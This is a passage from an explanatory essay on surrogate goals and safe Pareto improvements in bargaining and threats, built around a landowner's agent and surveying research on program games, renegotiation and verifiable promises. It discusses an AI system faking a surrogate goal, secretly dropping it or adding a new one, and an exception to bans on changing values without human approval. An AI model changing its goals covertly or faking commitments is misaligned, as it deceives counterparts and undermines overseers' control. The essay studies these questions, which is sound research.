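The second assumption is open to an objection based on Schelling's work on focal points, which shows that the names and setting of the options can affect what people choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should count as part of the description of the game, and they consider only games where it makes no difference. That is a large restriction for surrogate goals, because a button and a burning house are very different settings, and an agent who finds the button slightly ridiculous may stand firm where he would otherwise have given in. For the second assumption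 to hold, the landowner needs concession equivalence from his agent.

### Matching the outcomes

The proof for the Demand Game takes three steps.

The first is to remove the dominated actions from the original game. Suppose Aliceland sends only its leader to demand the desert. Its payoffs against Bobbesia's four actions, in the order of the table, are −5, −5, 1 and 2. Making the demand with an army brings −3, 2, 5 and 5, which is better in every case. Refraining without an army brings even less than demanding without one if the rival is unarmed, and no more if the rival is armed. The same holds for Bobbesia, so only the four outcomes in which both countries have armies remain.

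Under the new instructions, the commissions can only demand or refrain through their leaders, and they value a clash at −3. Their payoffs in the four possible outcomes are the same as in the four armed outcomes. By the second assumption, they will both demand the desert in the new game if and only if they would both have demanded it with armies, and the same holds for the other three outcomes.

The last step is to compare what the countries really get.

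| Aliceland, Bobbesia | True payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions act on | True payoffs with leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Demand, refrain | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, demand | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Refrain, refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country loses in any row, and both gain 4 in the first row. The new instructions are therefore a safe Pareto improvement, and a strict one if there is any chance of war.

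The two parliaments could sign the agreement without estimating how likely war was, even if they disagreed completely about how their commissions would play. If the commissions used the game's symmetric equilibrium, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time, and there would be a war in one case out of sixteen. The new instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If both commissions always insisted, the instructions would raise each country's payoff from −3 to 1. If Bobbesia's commission always yielded, the instructions would change nothing.

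By contrast, the parliaments might fail to agree on a single division of the desert to replace the game. If each expected the other side to yield, each would insist on a payoff of at least 2, but no outcome in the table gives the two countries more than 2 between them.

### When only one side changes its instructions

In the Demand Game, both countries must change their instructions, each on condition that the other does too. If Aliceland's commission left its army at home whatever Bobbesia did, Bobbesia could send its own and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Bobbesia could also cheat without an army by letting its commission act on the true payoffs. That commission would have nothing to fear from a clash of leaders and would always demand the desert, while Aliceland's commission, which still valued a clash at −3, would give way.

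Oesterheld and Conitzer propose an instruction to play the safe version if the other side's instruction is analogous, and otherwise to demand with an army. They prove that principals who can give such instructions can reach any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, provided the default is at least as good for each principal as the worst outcome the others could force on it.

A landowner with a hostile neighbour would rather have an arrangement that doesn't need the neighbour's signature. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a safe Pareto improvement *unilateral* if one player changes its delegate's actions or payoffs and everyone else keeps their original options and goals.

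In their example, two robots share a resource. The robots' owners disagree about which of two projects the robots should work on, but both want them to work on the same one. Robot 1 can steal from the resource or refrain. Robot 2 manages the resource and can control access tightly or leave it free. In the table, the number after each action is the project, and the payoff of Robot 1's owner comes first.

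| | Control, 1 | Control, 2 | Free, 1 | Free, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal, 1 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Steal, 2 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Refrain, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| Refrain, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

Stealing dominates refraining, so Robot 1 steals. Robot 2 expects this and controls access. That leaves the choice of project, which neither robot can settle by removing dominated actions.

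Robot 1's owner can improve on this on her own. She forbids her robot from stealing and changes the values it places on the remaining outcomes. Robot 2 then does better by leaving access free, whichever project it picks. The new game matches the old one as follows.

| Projects chosen by Robots 1 and 2 | Robot 1's new value | True payoffs before | True payoffs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
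| 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Robot 1's owner could choose her robot's new values to fit the old game, but she had no control over Robot 2's values. The new game matches the old one only because the true payoffs of Robot 2's owner happen to go up by exactly 1 in every row.

Someone who can commit alone may still have reason to choose a commitment that protects the other side. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that people who can't make elaborate commitments may still resist tricks that clearly leave them worse off, out of a sense of fairness, a desire for revenge or a wish to be known for resisting coercion. Robot 1's owner could try such a trick by ordering it to refrain and work on Project 2. Robot 2 would go along, and she would get 5, her best result in the new game, while the other owner would get 3, although he might have got 4 by default.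 The landowner faces the same choice between the button and a flat refusal to negotiate.

### A one-sided proof for the landowner

The same method works for the button if the landowner adds one more instruction. To keep the game small, suppose that the neighbour always carries out a threat after a refusal and that the agent must choose his policy before he knows whether she will make a threat. The landowner's payoff comes first.

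| Without the button | Agent gives in | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour threatens arson | −10, 10 | −100, −2 |
| Neighbour makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Now the landowner puts up the button and orders his agent to refuse every arson threat. The agent decides only how to answer button threats, and he values a press at −100. The neighbour loses 2 if she presses the button, exactly as she would if she committed arson.

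She now gets −2 if she threatens arson, whatever the agent has decided about the button, and 0 if she makes no threat. Threatening arson is therefore strictly dominated, and we can remove it under the first assumption. She can then either threaten the button or do nothing, and the payoffs that she and the agent act on are the same as in the table. By the second assumption, they play the new game as they would have played the old one. The only true payoff that changes is the landowner's after a refused threat, which rises from −100 to 0.

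The neighbour therefore only has to notice that one threat has stopped working and use the other. She doesn't have to adopt a new goal, sign anything or give her own delegate new instructions. She ends up exactly as well off as before in every case, which supports the claim by Oesterheld and colleagues that a surrogate goal does not harm the threatener.

The order to refuse arson threats makes the proof exact. Without it, the neighbour would do equally well with either threat, and neither would dominate the other. A small discount on pressing the button would not be enough, because both threats would still bring her 10 when the agent gave in. Arson would then be only *weakly* dominated, meaning never better and sometimes worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain that their first assumption can't simply be extended to weakly dominated actions, because in some games the order in which they are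 removed changes the result.

The discount also stops the games from matching. Any change of scale that keeps her payoff at 0 when she makes no threat and at 10 when the agent gives in also keeps it at −2 when she carries out a threat, but the discount changes that last payoff. A surrogate that relies on a discount is therefore only what DiGiovanni calls an approximate safe Pareto improvement.

The drawback of an exact guarantee is that the house is sure to burn if the neighbour overlooks the button and threatens the house instead. The proof rules this out only by assuming that nobody makes a strictly dominated threat. A landowner with an erratic neighbour might prefer an agent who treats both threats alike, even with a discount and a slightly weaker guarantee.

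### What parties give up by ignoring the odds

A deal can raise both players' average payoffs without being a safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game like Chicken in which each of the two pure equilibria gives 4 to one player and 0 to the other. The players could instead agree to an outcome worth 3 to each, which they would never reach by default because it requires dominated actions. If each equilibrium comes about half the time, each player gets 2 on average and would gain 1 by agreeing to the fixed outcome. But the deal is not a safe Pareto improvement, because whoever would have received 4 must still receive at least 4.

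Two people who trust the same forecast should take the deal. The safe method is for people without such a forecast, and they may gain less from it, or nothing.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld make safe gains possible in more games by using *token games*, in which the players commit to turning each combination of meaningless tokens into a real outcome and then choose their tokens. In one version, they can also commit to pay each other. Suppose two drivers get −9 each if they crash and 3 each if both swerve. If only the second driver swerves, the first gets 6 and the second gets 1. If only the first swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets 5. With payments, the first driver's four payoffs can change from −9, 6, 1 and 3 to −6, 6, 2 and 3.6, while the second driver's stay the same. Each new payoff for the first driver is 0.8 times the old one plus 1.2, so the structure of the game is unchanged.

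If the first driver got only 5 when the second swerved, payments between the two would not help, because every outcome except the crash would be worth 6 in total, leaving nothing to spare for an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. The drivers commit to replace the crash, worth −18 in total, with an outcome worth 6, and to give the difference of 24 to whoever holds a security. Each driver still ends up with −9 in that case, so both have the same reasons as before to avoid it. They sell the security beforehand and split the price.

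A buyer who thought each driver had a one-in-six chance of daring would expect the crash one time in 36 and pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67. Someone still has to forecast how the drivers will play, but that is now the buyer, who has no stake in how they play and no reason to posture. The buyer is making an ordinary bet and may lose money.

To see how often their methods would help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. Because real disputes are not randomly generated, the experiment is better evidence about which method is more powerful than about how many disputes it could settle.

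### Why compare only with the default?

The proof for the Demand Game shows that both countries prefer the new instructions to the old ones. Oesterheld himself pointed out in a post called *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* that this may not be enough. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, he asks what justifies choosing an arrangement over some strategy outside the original set, even if the arrangement improves on the strategies in that set.

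The Demand Game contains such a third option. Suppose the parliaments ban armies but let their commissions act on the true payoffs. A country that demands the desert then gets 1 if the other side also demands it and 2 if the other side refrains. A country that refrains gets 0 if the other side demands the desert and 1 if the other side also refrains. Both commissions therefore demand the desert, and each country gets 1 for certain.

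A parliament would prefer this plan if it expected its own commission to back down, because the safe improvement would then bring it 0. If it expected the other side to back down, it would prefer the safe improvement, which would bring it 2. The proof doesn't help it choose between them, since it compares each country's payoff only with what that country would have got in the original game.

In DiGiovanni's notation, the improvement guarantees that everyone does at least as well under Π(Γˢ) as under Π(Γ), where Γ is the true game, but not necessarily as well as under Π(Γ*), where Γ* is some other game the principals could have told their delegates to play. The merchant who ordered his caravan to resist unarmed bandits had found a Γ* he preferred.

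One of Oesterheld's proposed solutions is *decision factorization*, which splits the decision into stages. For surrogate goals, this means adopting the surrogate before making other commitments. The landowner first decides only whether to adopt the surrogate, given that his agent will set the policy later. The third option doesn't come up as long as the agent making that later choice dreads the button.

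This repair depends on the principal's willingness to take the decisions in that order, and the payoffs don't force the landowner to do so. If he can think of the stubborn policy before the first stage, he can compare it with the others and may decide not to split the decision. He needs a further reason to split it, such as the likelihood that the neighbour will accept a surrogate only from someone who has handed over the later decision.

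### A definition that covers every starting point

DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap with an improvement that works for any strategies, and his agenda defines safe Pareto improvements broadly enough to allow this. Let p again be the programs the parties start with, and let P be a set of possible choices of p. A transformation f is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p in P, all parties do at least as well under f(p) as under p.

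In this definition, the improvement is the change itself, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer had applied the term to the new game. Their version corresponds to a particular choice of P, in which every p pairs the true game Γ with some way Π in which the delegates might play it. The transformation keeps Π and replaces Γ with Γˢ or, with a token game, with the tokens and the rule for turning them into real outcomes.

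The guarantee is stronger when it covers more of the ways the parties might play. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé allow any programs and look for ways to transform them that help the parties whichever programs they would have used. If those programs would have ended in conflict, the transformation replaces the conflict with an outcome that is better for everyone.

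A third option is then no longer an alternative to the improvement, because the parties can apply f to it as well. Applying f would not change the plan in which both leaders always demand the desert, because no outcome is better for both countries than the one it leads to. If the plan were instead for both to always demand the desert with armies, f would replace the resulting war with a better outcome.

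But f does not determine which plan the countries start from. The one that expects to back down still prefers the plan that guarantees it 1, and the other still prefers a plan without that guarantee. DiGiovanni therefore treats it as a separate question when parties would choose to apply such a transformation, even if it would leave them all better off whatever they had planned. His tests of participation independence and foreknowledge independence restrict the p that a party uses as the input to f. The definition alone does not require p to be how the parties would have bargained without the improvement.

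### Inferring improvements from constraints between games

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, drop the idea of a default. A principal must choose one of several games for other people to play. She may be a friend of the players or care only about her own interests. She can't predict how any of the games will turn out, but she has some beliefs about how their outcomes are related.

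Beliefs about how play in one game relates to play in another can be represented as a *binary constraint structure*. Each game is a variable whose possible values are its outcomes. Each belief is a constraint on a pair of games, such as "if both players would dare in this game, they would both dare in that one". An assignment gives each game one outcome, and it is *satisfying* if it breaks none of the constraints. Game Y is a *safe improvement* on game X if, in every satisfying assignment, the principal likes the outcome of Y at least as much as that of X. If she ranks outcomes by whether they are better for all the players, Y is a *safe Pareto improvement* on X.

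The illustration uses three versions of Chicken. The first has an extra action that is strictly dominated, and the second is the same game without it. The third has the same structure as the second, but each payoff x is replaced by 2x + 4, which is higher for every outcome in the example. The first assumption links the first version to the second, and the second assumption links the second to the third. Together, these links imply that the players always do better in the third version than in the first, so the principal can choose the third without predicting who will swerve.

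These assumptions would not help her choose between Chicken and a game that paid each player $5. Some outcomes of Chicken might be better than $5 for a player and others worse, and no constraint rules any of them out. The assumptions also don't rank the safe improvement against the third option in the Demand Game. Treating all the games as equals lets her compare any pair, but it leaves many pairs unranked.

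In their earlier paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement provable from their two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players. This means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The hard part is mapping the actions left after dominated ones are removed onto other actions of the original game so that nobody loses.

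The 2025 paper instead starts with a given list of games and constraints, and the problem is to decide whether one game is a safe improvement on another. With arbitrary constraints, this problem is co-NP-complete. One assignment that satisfies the constraints but makes the supposed improvement worse than the other game refutes the claim, while confirming it requires ruling out every such assignment.

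A reasoner could try to avoid that search by combining a few constraints at a time. For example, links from X to Y and from Y to Z give a link from X to Z. If one chain of reasoning limits Y to two outcomes and another rules out one of them, only one remains. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such local steps can miss improvements when the constraints are arbitrary.

They also prove that the local steps find every safe improvement if the constraints are *max-closed*. Constraints are max-closed if one can rank each game's outcomes so that, whenever a constraint allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair made up of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. Most natural general assumptions meet this condition, including the removal of dominated actions and the matching of isomorphic games. With such constraints, there is an efficient algorithm for a finite list of games, and the local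 steps still find every safe improvement when the list is infinite.

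## Getting both sides to agree and keeping the commitment in place

The proofs about the button assume that the neighbour knows what the agent will do. In practice the landowner has to convince her, and she knows that he would profit from deceiving her.

### Believing in the button

The neighbour chooses her threat based on what she thinks the agent cares about, even if she is wrong. Baumann therefore considers merely faking the surrogate goal. The landowner could announce that his agent dreads the button and privately tell the agent to ignore it. In the earlier example, the landowner loses an average of 18 per threat without a button and 8 with a genuine one. If the neighbour believed in a fake, he would lose nothing, because the agent would always refuse and the most she would do is press the button. Even if she saw through the fake four times in ten and threatened the house instead, he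 would lose only 7.2 on average.

The neighbour can do the same sums, so she has good reason to be suspicious, and even slight doubt can ruin the arrangement. Nearly all her profit comes from the fields she receives, and an agent who is only pretending never hands one over. Suppose she is 99% sure that the button is genuine and would lose 2 by pressing it, as she would by setting a fire. Threatening to press the button then brings her about 7.71 on average, while threatening arson brings her 7.8. To make her prefer the button, the landowner would have to reduce her loss from pressing it to about 1.15. If she were less than 97.5% sure, she would prefer arson even if she could press the button without any loss.

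If the landowner had his agent refuse half of all arson threats, such threats would bring the threatener only 4.5, and she would switch to the button once she was 62.5% sure of it. But if she stayed unconvinced, the landowner would lose 30 per threat instead of 18.

Repeated dealings tend to expose a pretender. Suppose a genuine agent refuses one threat in five, a pretender refuses every threat, and a neighbour initially thinks the two are equally likely. After one refusal, the neighbour would put the odds that the agent is a pretender at five to one, and after two, at 25 to one. But a genuine agent will occasionally refuse twice in a row too, and the neighbour would then suspect him just as strongly.

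If a neighbour wrongly thinks the button is a ruse, he will threaten to burn down the house instead. The landowner is then no worse off than before, unless he has ordered his agent to refuse every arson threat.

Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce a surrogate goal before adopting it. Someone who already dreads a platinum sphere has a strong motive to hide this, since anyone who finds out can use it against him. A person who planned to change his own values would therefore have to tell everyone first. The landowner can announce the change easily because he never dreads the button himself. The designers of an AI system could avoid the problem by building in the surrogate from the start.

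### What would count as proof

A contract is the most familiar kind of proof, but a court can enforce only what it can observe. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a promise *ex post verifiable* if others can detect a breach from what the parties do. They argue that almost any outside enforcement depends on this, whether the penalty is a fine or a ruined reputation. A promise to treat the button like the house is not ex post verifiable, because when the agent refuses a button threat, nobody can tell whether he would have refused a threat of arson that day.

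The landowner could make the promise checkable by leaving the decision to chance. When the neighbour threatened the button, the agent would publicly draw a ball from a bag of four white balls and one black one, and refuse only if he drew the black one. The neighbour could then see whether the agent kept the promise. She might still argue that the landowner would have made refusal less likely if his house had been at stake.

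Another option is to change what the agent wants, for instance by cutting his fee after a press, and to show the neighbour the agent's contract. She then has to be sure that nobody is secretly paying him the difference. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this kind of delegation requires a lot of insight into how the delegate decides. They think nobody can get that insight when the people deciding have a stake in the outcome and make the decision in their own heads.

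Computer programs are easier to inspect. A standard example uses the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two players would both do well if they cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Each player hands in a program that can read the other's code. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players hand it in, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program. If the land agent were a program, the neighbour could read its rule about buttons in the same way.

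Baumann also mentions simulation. If the neighbour could run a faithful copy of the agent, she could threaten the copy a thousand times with fire and a thousand times with the button, and compare how often it gave in. She could then learn whether the agent gives in equally often to both threats, which a court can't determine, provided the copy couldn't tell a test from a real threat.

Some of these methods have rough real-world counterparts. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* mentions countries writing climate bills that bind them only if other countries' bills contain certain terms, and smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out transactions automatically. Both let others read what a party will do under stated conditions, but not why it chose those conditions.

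### Getting rid of the surrogate later

Even if the neighbour is convinced, she may wonder whether the agent will still dread the button next year. Yudkowsky thought that an AI system would have a motive to delete such a goal and expected it to leave the goal out of any successor it built. In his terms, the goal is not *reflectively consistent*, meaning that an agent with the goal would choose not to keep it. The agent might also adopt a second surrogate goal to deflect threats from the button.

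The landowner's agent would be more tempted to adopt a second surrogate goal than to drop the first. He dreads a button press exactly as much as a fire. If he stopped caring about the button and the neighbour knew it, she would go back to threatening arson, and he would expect one fire for every press he had avoided, which by his own standards gains him nothing. If he stopped caring in secret, he would refuse every button threat, and she would press the button after half of her threats instead of a tenth. The agent as he is now would hate that. But if he came to dread the ringing of a certain bell instead, he could hope for an end to both presses and fires.

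The landowner has a simpler motive for abandoning the surrogate. Once the neighbour believes that the agent cares about the button, the landowner would like the agent to stop giving away fields because of it. Any commitment to keep the surrogate therefore has to bind the principal as well as the agent.

Baumann first replies that the agent could have a rule against changing its goals, which it might keep because it valued its current goals for their own sake. He admits it isn't clear how to do this. Making changes impossible could be a mistake if the agent later discovered a good reason for one. If the surrogate goal is dormant until a threat triggers it, he sees no motive for the agent to remove the trigger while it is still following its original goals.

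A ban on changing goals can also come too early. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone.

Baumann's other reply avoids changing goals altogether. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* acts on the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, even if another choice looks better once a threat has arrived. If the landowner bargains for himself this way, the landowner has nothing to lose by refusing when the neighbour threatens the button. But a policy of ignoring the button would have led a well-informed neighbour to threaten his house, at an average loss of 18, while a policy of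 treating the two alike loses him only 8, so he treats them alike. He has no added goal to delete, so Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply.

This solves the problem of stability for agents that really reason this way, but the neighbour still has to know that the landowner is one of them. If she couldn't see his policy, his best policy to adopt in advance might be to fake the commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a kind of commitment, so someone who makes that resolution has to prove it like any other commitment.

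### Reasons to stay out

Parties may distrust an arrangement even if they are sure everyone will keep to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda lists three worries, which apply both to surrogate goals and to arrangements that both sides must join.

The other participants may bargain harder because they no longer fear a breakdown, as the merchant did once he expected the bandits to be unarmed. A party can protect itself by joining only with participants who satisfy participation independence, meaning that their demands don't depend on whether it joins.

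This protection doesn't work against people who never join. They might treat participants more harshly because they expect anyone who has arranged to suffer less if bargaining fails to take more risks or give in more easily. Whether a party should worry about this depends on what it believes about outsiders, so any proof that it should join has to make assumptions about those beliefs.

The remaining problem is that the parties may insist on different improvements. Suppose two countries would both rather settle a territorial dispute by lottery than by war. The stronger one will accept only a lottery that matches its chances of winning the war, and the weaker one will accept only even odds. They may go to war even though each has offered a way to avoid it. Researchers call this the *SPI selection problem*. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the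 general point that parties who can agree to avoid waste may still insist on different ways of avoiding it.

The landowner has a small version of this problem. He wants pressing the button to be as bad for the neighbour as committing arson, while she wants to press it without any loss to herself. The difference is worth at most 0.2 to her per threat, but she could keep threatening the house until he gave in.

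### Renegotiation programs

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé look for conditions under which each party would join out of self-interest. Their players submit programs that can read each other's code. Each player chooses the program that does best on average under its own forecast of what the other will submit, and that forecast may be badly wrong.

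In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. Each assistant thinks the other will probably give way to a program that always names the same slot. Both therefore submit programs that always name their own employer's best slot, and the meeting never takes place.

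A *renegotiation program* wraps a procedure around whatever program the player would otherwise have used, which they call the default program:

1. If the other player's program does not renegotiate, act as the default program would.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both sides used their default programs.
3. If both sides propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, keep to the default outcome.

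The assistants could agree in this way to meet in the third slot whenever their demands don't match. They would bargain as stubbornly as before, but each would get 1 instead of 0 from a mismatch.

A player loses nothing by adding this wrapper if it is certain that the other side won't punish it, meaning that when renegotiation doesn't happen, the other program will respond to the wrapped program exactly as it would have responded to the default inside. The wrapper then makes no difference unless both sides propose the same improvement, in which case both do at least as well as without it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also assume that a player who expects to do equally well either way will renegotiate.

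The programs still have to propose exactly the same improvement. The next version lets each player announce a set of acceptable outcomes instead. If the sets overlap, a rule that both sides accepted beforehand picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands. The players don't need to argue over the rule, because a player who dislikes it can get the same result as changing it by announcing a different set.

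Larger sets make an overlap more likely but can leave a player worse off. Suppose the first assistant's set overlaps with the other's at an outcome worth 2 to its own employer and 0.8 to the other. If it adds the third slot, worth 1 to each, the rule might pick that instead. To avoid this, each player's set can depend on the other player's program. The first assistant works out what its employer would get without any additions, then adds only outcomes that leave its employer no worse off and give the other employer no more than 1. Here, it would add outcomes worth between 2 and 3 to its own employer and exactly 1 to the other. If the talks would have ended with no meeting, it would add outcomes worth between 1 and 3 to its own employer and exactly 1 to the other.

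If both assistants follow this recipe after a breakdown, their sets overlap at a payoff of 1 each. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse, and 1 is the least that either employer gets from any efficient outcome. This pair of lowest payoffs is called the *Pareto meet minimum*. The main theorem is that each player expects to do at least as well if it extends its set in this way, and that if all players do so, none ends up below this minimum.

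### Why the fallback doesn't invite aggression

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* illustrates the idea with two countries that want to divide a territory worth 100. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that costs each of them 50. The worst efficient outcome for either country is to give up the whole territory and get 0. Each can therefore offer to replace the war with an outcome worth 0 to the other side. This gives the other side no reason to provoke a breakdown, because it could get the same by surrendering. The offers make no difference if the talks succeed, and if the talks fail, both countries avoid the loss of 50.

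A more generous offer could backfire. If one country promised the other 30 after a breakdown, the other would have little reason to accept less than 30 in the talks. The theorem therefore guarantees only the minimum. A player can hold beliefs that satisfy all the theorem's assumptions and still refuse to offer more, so the bound can't be raised in general. The territory may still go to waste, with both countries getting 0.

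In the dispute over the field, the landowner's worst efficient outcome is giving up the field, a loss of 10, and the neighbour's is getting nothing. Renegotiation would therefore guarantee that he never lost more than 10 and she never lost anything, compared with losses of 100 for him and 2 for her after a fire. The button can be better for him because he loses nothing when she presses it, but she still loses 2. The renegotiation guarantee also depends on both taking part, whereas the landowner can set up his button alone.

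### Doubts about the result

In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk says it wants to relax or better understand several of the theorem's assumptions. One is that the players commit simultaneously, but a real party might announce its commitment first to influence the others. The centre reports unpublished work in which the main argument seems to hold without this assumption, but it wants to check this more carefully.

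The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may fail if players ignore the details of each other's programs. Players who respond to those details would plausibly treat two programs that make the same demands the same way, even if only one renegotiates. But a player may avoid looking at the details for fear that others will exploit how it responds to them. It might check only whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder if so. A party that expected this would have a reason not to use them.

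The procedure itself also has a flaw. It offers the fallback to anyone who uses a program of the right general type, even one that demands more because the fallback leaves little to lose by doing so. The obvious repair is to offer the fallback only to programs that haven't raised their demands for this reason. The centre thinks the repair looks straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed formally that it works.

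All of this depends on each player being able to verify what the other's program would have done in situations that never arise, although full delegation to an agent with a real surrogate goal might make that unnecessary. People can't show each other their code, so something simpler would be more useful for them.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* examines how much players can achieve by making promises if anyone can see when a promise is broken. The players can keep their own goals and bargain for themselves.

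The simplest promise is to give up some options, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call *disarmament*. In their example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each can make a high, medium or low demand. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the fine print, so Bob insists on a simple contract, although a more complicated one would suit them both better. Alice then promises all their friends that she won't use loopholes, and she would be too ashamed to break her word, so Bob no longer needs the simple contract. Every combination of demands now gives each of them a payoff exactly 1 higher than before, so their reasons for choosing one demand over another stay the same.

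Such a promise can be hard to find. Deciding whether any disarmament would work in a given game is NP-complete, even if only one of the two players gives anything up. Checking one proposed disarmament is as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for that problem, but they don't think it is NP-complete.

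A token game requires more of the players. For example, two countries dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part by making an announcement or sending its navy. They agree to write down their choices, reveal them simultaneously, and then do what their agreement specifies for that combination.

| Choices of the two countries | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with tokens |
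|---|---|---|
| Announce, announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Announce, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Navy, announce | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries should choose as they would have without the agreement. They produce the last row by tossing a coin to decide whether to share the passage or go to war. The middle rows use outcomes that the countries would never reach by themselves, in which both claim the entire seaway, including each other's established waters. If one does so with its navy and the other by announcement, the payoffs are 8 and −1. A lottery that favours one country by two to one therefore gives it 5 and the other 2. Everyone can see the papers and the draw, and so can check whether the countries keep their promise.

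A computer can quickly determine whether a token game with lotteries would help. If the players have to assign a single outcome to each combination of tokens, the problem is still manageable for any fixed number of players, but it becomes NP-complete for some compact descriptions of games with many players.

With two players, a token game that keeps the structure of the original has to stretch or shift all of a player's payoffs in the same way. If two different default outcomes are already efficient, their payoffs cannot change, and this fixes the payoffs of every other outcome. For the landowner, a peaceful surrender of the field and the absence of any threat are both efficient, so no token game of this kind can make the fire less harmful. The surrogate goal avoids this restriction because the agent's payoffs no longer match his employer's.

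The third kind of promise would help him. It is for players who can prove what they would have done by default, for example because they had planned to follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. They promise to follow a rule that sets their action according to that default. The landowner and the neighbour could agree that whenever they would have ended up with a fire, she would press a button instead. If all players can prove their defaults, such an improvement exists whenever any outcome they might reach is inefficient, and a computer can quickly determine whether one exists. If only one player can, determining this is NP-hard (at least as hard as an NP-complete problem), even with two players.

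The neighbour has no proof of the landowner's default. The landowner could claim that he would have refused, knowing that a refusal is now harmless. Promises of this kind are easy to enforce once the defaults are known, but they don't settle how to get people to reveal their defaults honestly when they could gain by lying.

### Never giving in

A landowner who never gave in to threats would need none of this if everyone knew about his policy in time. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that many people feel strongly that they shouldn't give in because doing so encourages others to extort them too. A policy of giving in only occasionally can also work. If the neighbour always carries out refused threats, she gains 10 from each concession and loses 2 from each refusal, so she loses on average when the agent gives in to fewer than one in six threats.

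But she may commit to a threat before she learns his policy. Suppose she believes that four landowners in five never give in and that the fifth always does. She still gains 0.4 on average by committing. If she then faces a landowner who never gives in, the house burns. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* similarly argues that parties who are unsure about each other may find the risk of conflict worth taking, even though everyone regrets any conflict that follows.

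She could try to make her threat revocable, so that it lapsed if she found that the landowner had already committed to refusing. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a similar escape clause for AI systems that make incompatible demands, but objects that the other side would exploit it by making high demands, so each system might prefer to stay committed whatever happened. In the neighbour's case, every landowner would have a reason to commit to refusing as soon as he heard about the clause.

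Updateless decision theory doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that agents who choose their policies in advance rely on their beliefs at the time, so agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash. The theory also doesn't always recommend refusing threats. In the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, one participant considers a threatener that behaves like a boulder, doing the same thing whatever policy its target has. Refusing can't deter such a threatener, so the participant expects an updateless agent to give in. This gives the neighbour a reason to appear equally unresponsive.

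The landowner can combine a surrogate goal with a policy of refusal, and the surrogate saves him most when his agent never gives in. If the neighbour carries out half of her refused threats, a genuine button reduces his average loss from 50 to 0, and she loses 1 per threat either way. She has no new grievance as long as the agent would have refused just as often with only the house at stake. The landowner should adopt the surrogate before he commits to refusing, as he should before making other bargaining commitments.

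However, the two measures share a weakness. A neighbour who commits herself before she hears of the landowner's refusals has probably not heard of his button either, and will have sworn to burn the house. The landowner therefore has to publicise the button long before any quarrel begins. It would also help if people worded their threats so that they could keep their word by pressing a button instead.

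## Building a surrogate goal into a language-model agent and testing it

The landowner can't easily find out whether his agent would give way to the button as often as to a fire, because he has only a few past threats to judge by. It would be easier if the agent were a language model, a program that responds to text with text. He could describe a threat of arson to it twenty times and count how often it gave in, then do the same with the button. Oesterheld and colleagues ran tests of this kind in what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models concession-equivalent, meaning that a model would respond to a harmless threat just as it would to a real one.

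### Burning money instead of doing harm

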